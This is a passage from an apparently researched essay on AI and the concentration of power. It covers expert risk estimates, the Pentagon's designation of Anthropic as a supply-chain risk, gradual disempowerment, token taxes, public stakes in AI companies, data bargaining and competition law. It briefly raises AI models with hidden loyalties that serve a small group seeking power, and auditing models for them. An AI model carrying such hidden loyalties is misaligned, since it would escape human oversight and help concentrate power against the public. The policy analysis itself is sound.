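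Concentration of power scored 3.47, close behind the three highest risks at 3.49. On average, the experts gave it an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) if governments and companies carried on as before, and an 11% chance with practical, cost-effective countermeasures. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included concentration of power, more than any other risk except weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%).

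The 18% chance of catastrophe includes outcomes other than dictatorship, since the study's description of this risk also covers unfair distribution of AI's benefits. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as permanent authoritarian rule. An expert who thought mainly about money would reach the threshold much sooner than one who thought about the end of democracy, because $100 billion is only about 7% of Anthropic's stock market value in November. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as beliefs, not measured frequencies. The numbers are better evidence that specialists rank the problem high than of how likely any of the routes is.

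### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The simplest objection to this argument is that governments control the law and armed force. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense shows how much that can matter. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. A federal court in California had found in August that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills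 Kramer.

The state was able to penalize Anthropic, one of the richest AI developers, and the company's remedy was to go to court. The penalty did not seriously damage Anthropic, which went public at a valuation of well over $1 trillion less than two months after the ruling. The court's majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models after selling them was a security risk. That argument resembles Hadshar's worry about systems with hidden loyalties.

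But in this case the developer asked for limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government refused. A state that can overrule a developer stops the developer from ruling, but the officials who win may become the small group that controls the AI workforce. Hadshar similarly argues that oversight measures that make it harder for companies to seize power can make it easier for governments to do so.

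### Voters and rivals

Voters could also tax the few owners of AI and share out the proceeds. Wiblin put a version of this to Duvenaud, suggesting that if people own all the AI systems, they will receive the profits and end up richer than ever. Duvenaud replied that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet missed most of the new wealth. He thinks legal ownership may not protect people who neither produce anything nor understand the economy they own, though he admits he has no conclusive argument that they would lose everything. But the aristocrats lost ground to the people who owned the factories, so their decline is better evidence that owners of older assets can fall behind than that owners of new ones will.

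Kulveit and colleagues have a stronger reply to the idea that voters could tax the gains. When people live on payments from the state instead of paying taxes to it, they lose some of their economic power over the state, and it gains power over them. Redistribution solves the income problem, but it makes everyone rely more on the government staying honest. Duvenaud adds that millions of people without jobs would have time to protest, and a government that could not manage the protests might restrict their freedom. It would also no longer need to let them move freely to get to work.

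Rivalry protects better against a single ruler than against most people losing influence. Anthropic and backers of OpenAI funded opposing campaigns in the midterms, and most powerful people would lose if one group took control. But competition pushes companies and countries to replace people wherever AI does the work more cheaply. A country that kept human officials and soldiers on principle might fall behind one that did not. Even if ten equally strong developers prevented any one of them from dominating, workers could still be left without bargaining power.

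Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes matters worse. It describes a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas people form movements, governments change course and fear of a technology can alter its development long before it matures. The attention that AI money brought to AI regulation in 2026 is a small example. Jedlička does not conclude that things will turn out well, and thinks the conflict itself could be severe. Resistance is most likely to work while people can still strike, refuse to serve or withhold taxes, so much depends on whether people become alarmed before AI has replaced their work, service and taxes.

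### Taxing AI

A tax on capital addresses the government's loss of revenue. Irwin and colleagues favour a token tax, a surcharge on the units of text that developers bill for. At a rate of 10%, a developer would owe 10 cents on each $1 of tokens sold. The customer's country would collect the tax, so Kenya could tax a model that runs in Virginia. Cloud companies would check developers' token counts, apply a standard rate where they could not check, and inspect the model's internal workings as a last resort. Irwin and colleagues judge that this would harm innovation less than a corporate tax or a tax on computation, but they have not measured the effect.

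Their version has a large gap because it exempts AI that one business sells to another. An insurer that replaces its clerks with AI would pay nothing, even though this kind of automation removes wages from the tax base. Firms that run open-weight models on their own computers would also be hard to tax.

If the tax did cover insurers, it would reduce developers' profits only where they lacked competitors. Competing developers charge $10 a claim, which just covers their costs, so they would have to pass a 10% tax on to the insurers. A developer with no competitors already charges the $50 maximum, so it would pay the $5 tax itself and keep $35 a claim instead of $40.

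Even a well-designed tax leaves the state dependent on AI revenue, as oil states depend on oil. That dependence is dangerous unless voters control the government.

### Public stakes in AI companies

Public ownership acts on the sixth factor by spreading the profits from shares. Drago and Laine point to Norway's oil fund, which is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. A 5% return on that would be about $15,000 per person each year. The fund is a good model for sharing money, but it is less certain as a model for sharing power, because its success relies on institutions Norway already had. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019) in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, except those that were already quite democratic.

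A government could give the shares to citizens directly instead of managing them in a fund. The shares would then be people's own property, which an unfriendly government would have to confiscate openly. But people might sell in a crash to the buyers with cash whom Marx expected to profit from falling prices, so sales would need some restriction.

### Bargaining over data

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that writers, researchers and other producers of information bargain collectively with AI developers. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition drives its price towards zero, and most of its value goes to whoever can process it on a large scale. Suppose the archives of 1,000 publishers together make a model $100 million more valuable, but the developer could do without any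 one of them. A publisher bargaining alone could get almost nothing, but all 1,000 together could ask for up to $100 million.

This would give people something new to withhold as their labour loses value. It would need trustworthy organisations to negotiate, and an exemption from competition law, which might otherwise treat the publishers as a cartel. Vincent and colleagues doubt that regulation alone would be enough, given AI companies' political influence. Their proposal is weakened because developers already hold much of what people have written and increasingly train models on text from other models, or on problems whose answers software can check. Fresh information, such as news or new scientific data, probably offers the best bargaining position.

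### Competition law and access to the best models

Competition authorities can block mergers among developers, or stop cloud companies from using their shares in a developer to weaken it as a rival. These measures target market power and make it less likely that one group alone has the strongest AI. They do not help workers keep their leverage and may weaken it, since competition makes AI cheaper and cheaper AI replaces people sooner. Hadshar also acknowledges that a sole developer would feel less pressure to skimp on safety.

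Several of Hadshar's proposals deal with the AI workforce directly. Developers could train models to obey the law regardless of who gives the orders, and outside auditors could check the models for hidden loyalties. Legislatures and auditors could have access to the most capable models even when the public does not, and insiders who report wrongdoing could get stronger legal protection. These measures would cost much less than a public fund, but a government or company intent on seizing power could remove them unless someone else could enforce them.

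Kulveit and colleagues see limits on AI's role mostly as stopgaps, because the more such limits cost, the more companies and countries gain by evading them. Irwin and colleagues want taxes in place before governments lose their reasons to look after citizens. Transformer judged in November that the midterms had made strong AI legislation in the United States much more likely, but President Trump would still have to sign any bill from the Congress that takes office in January 2027.
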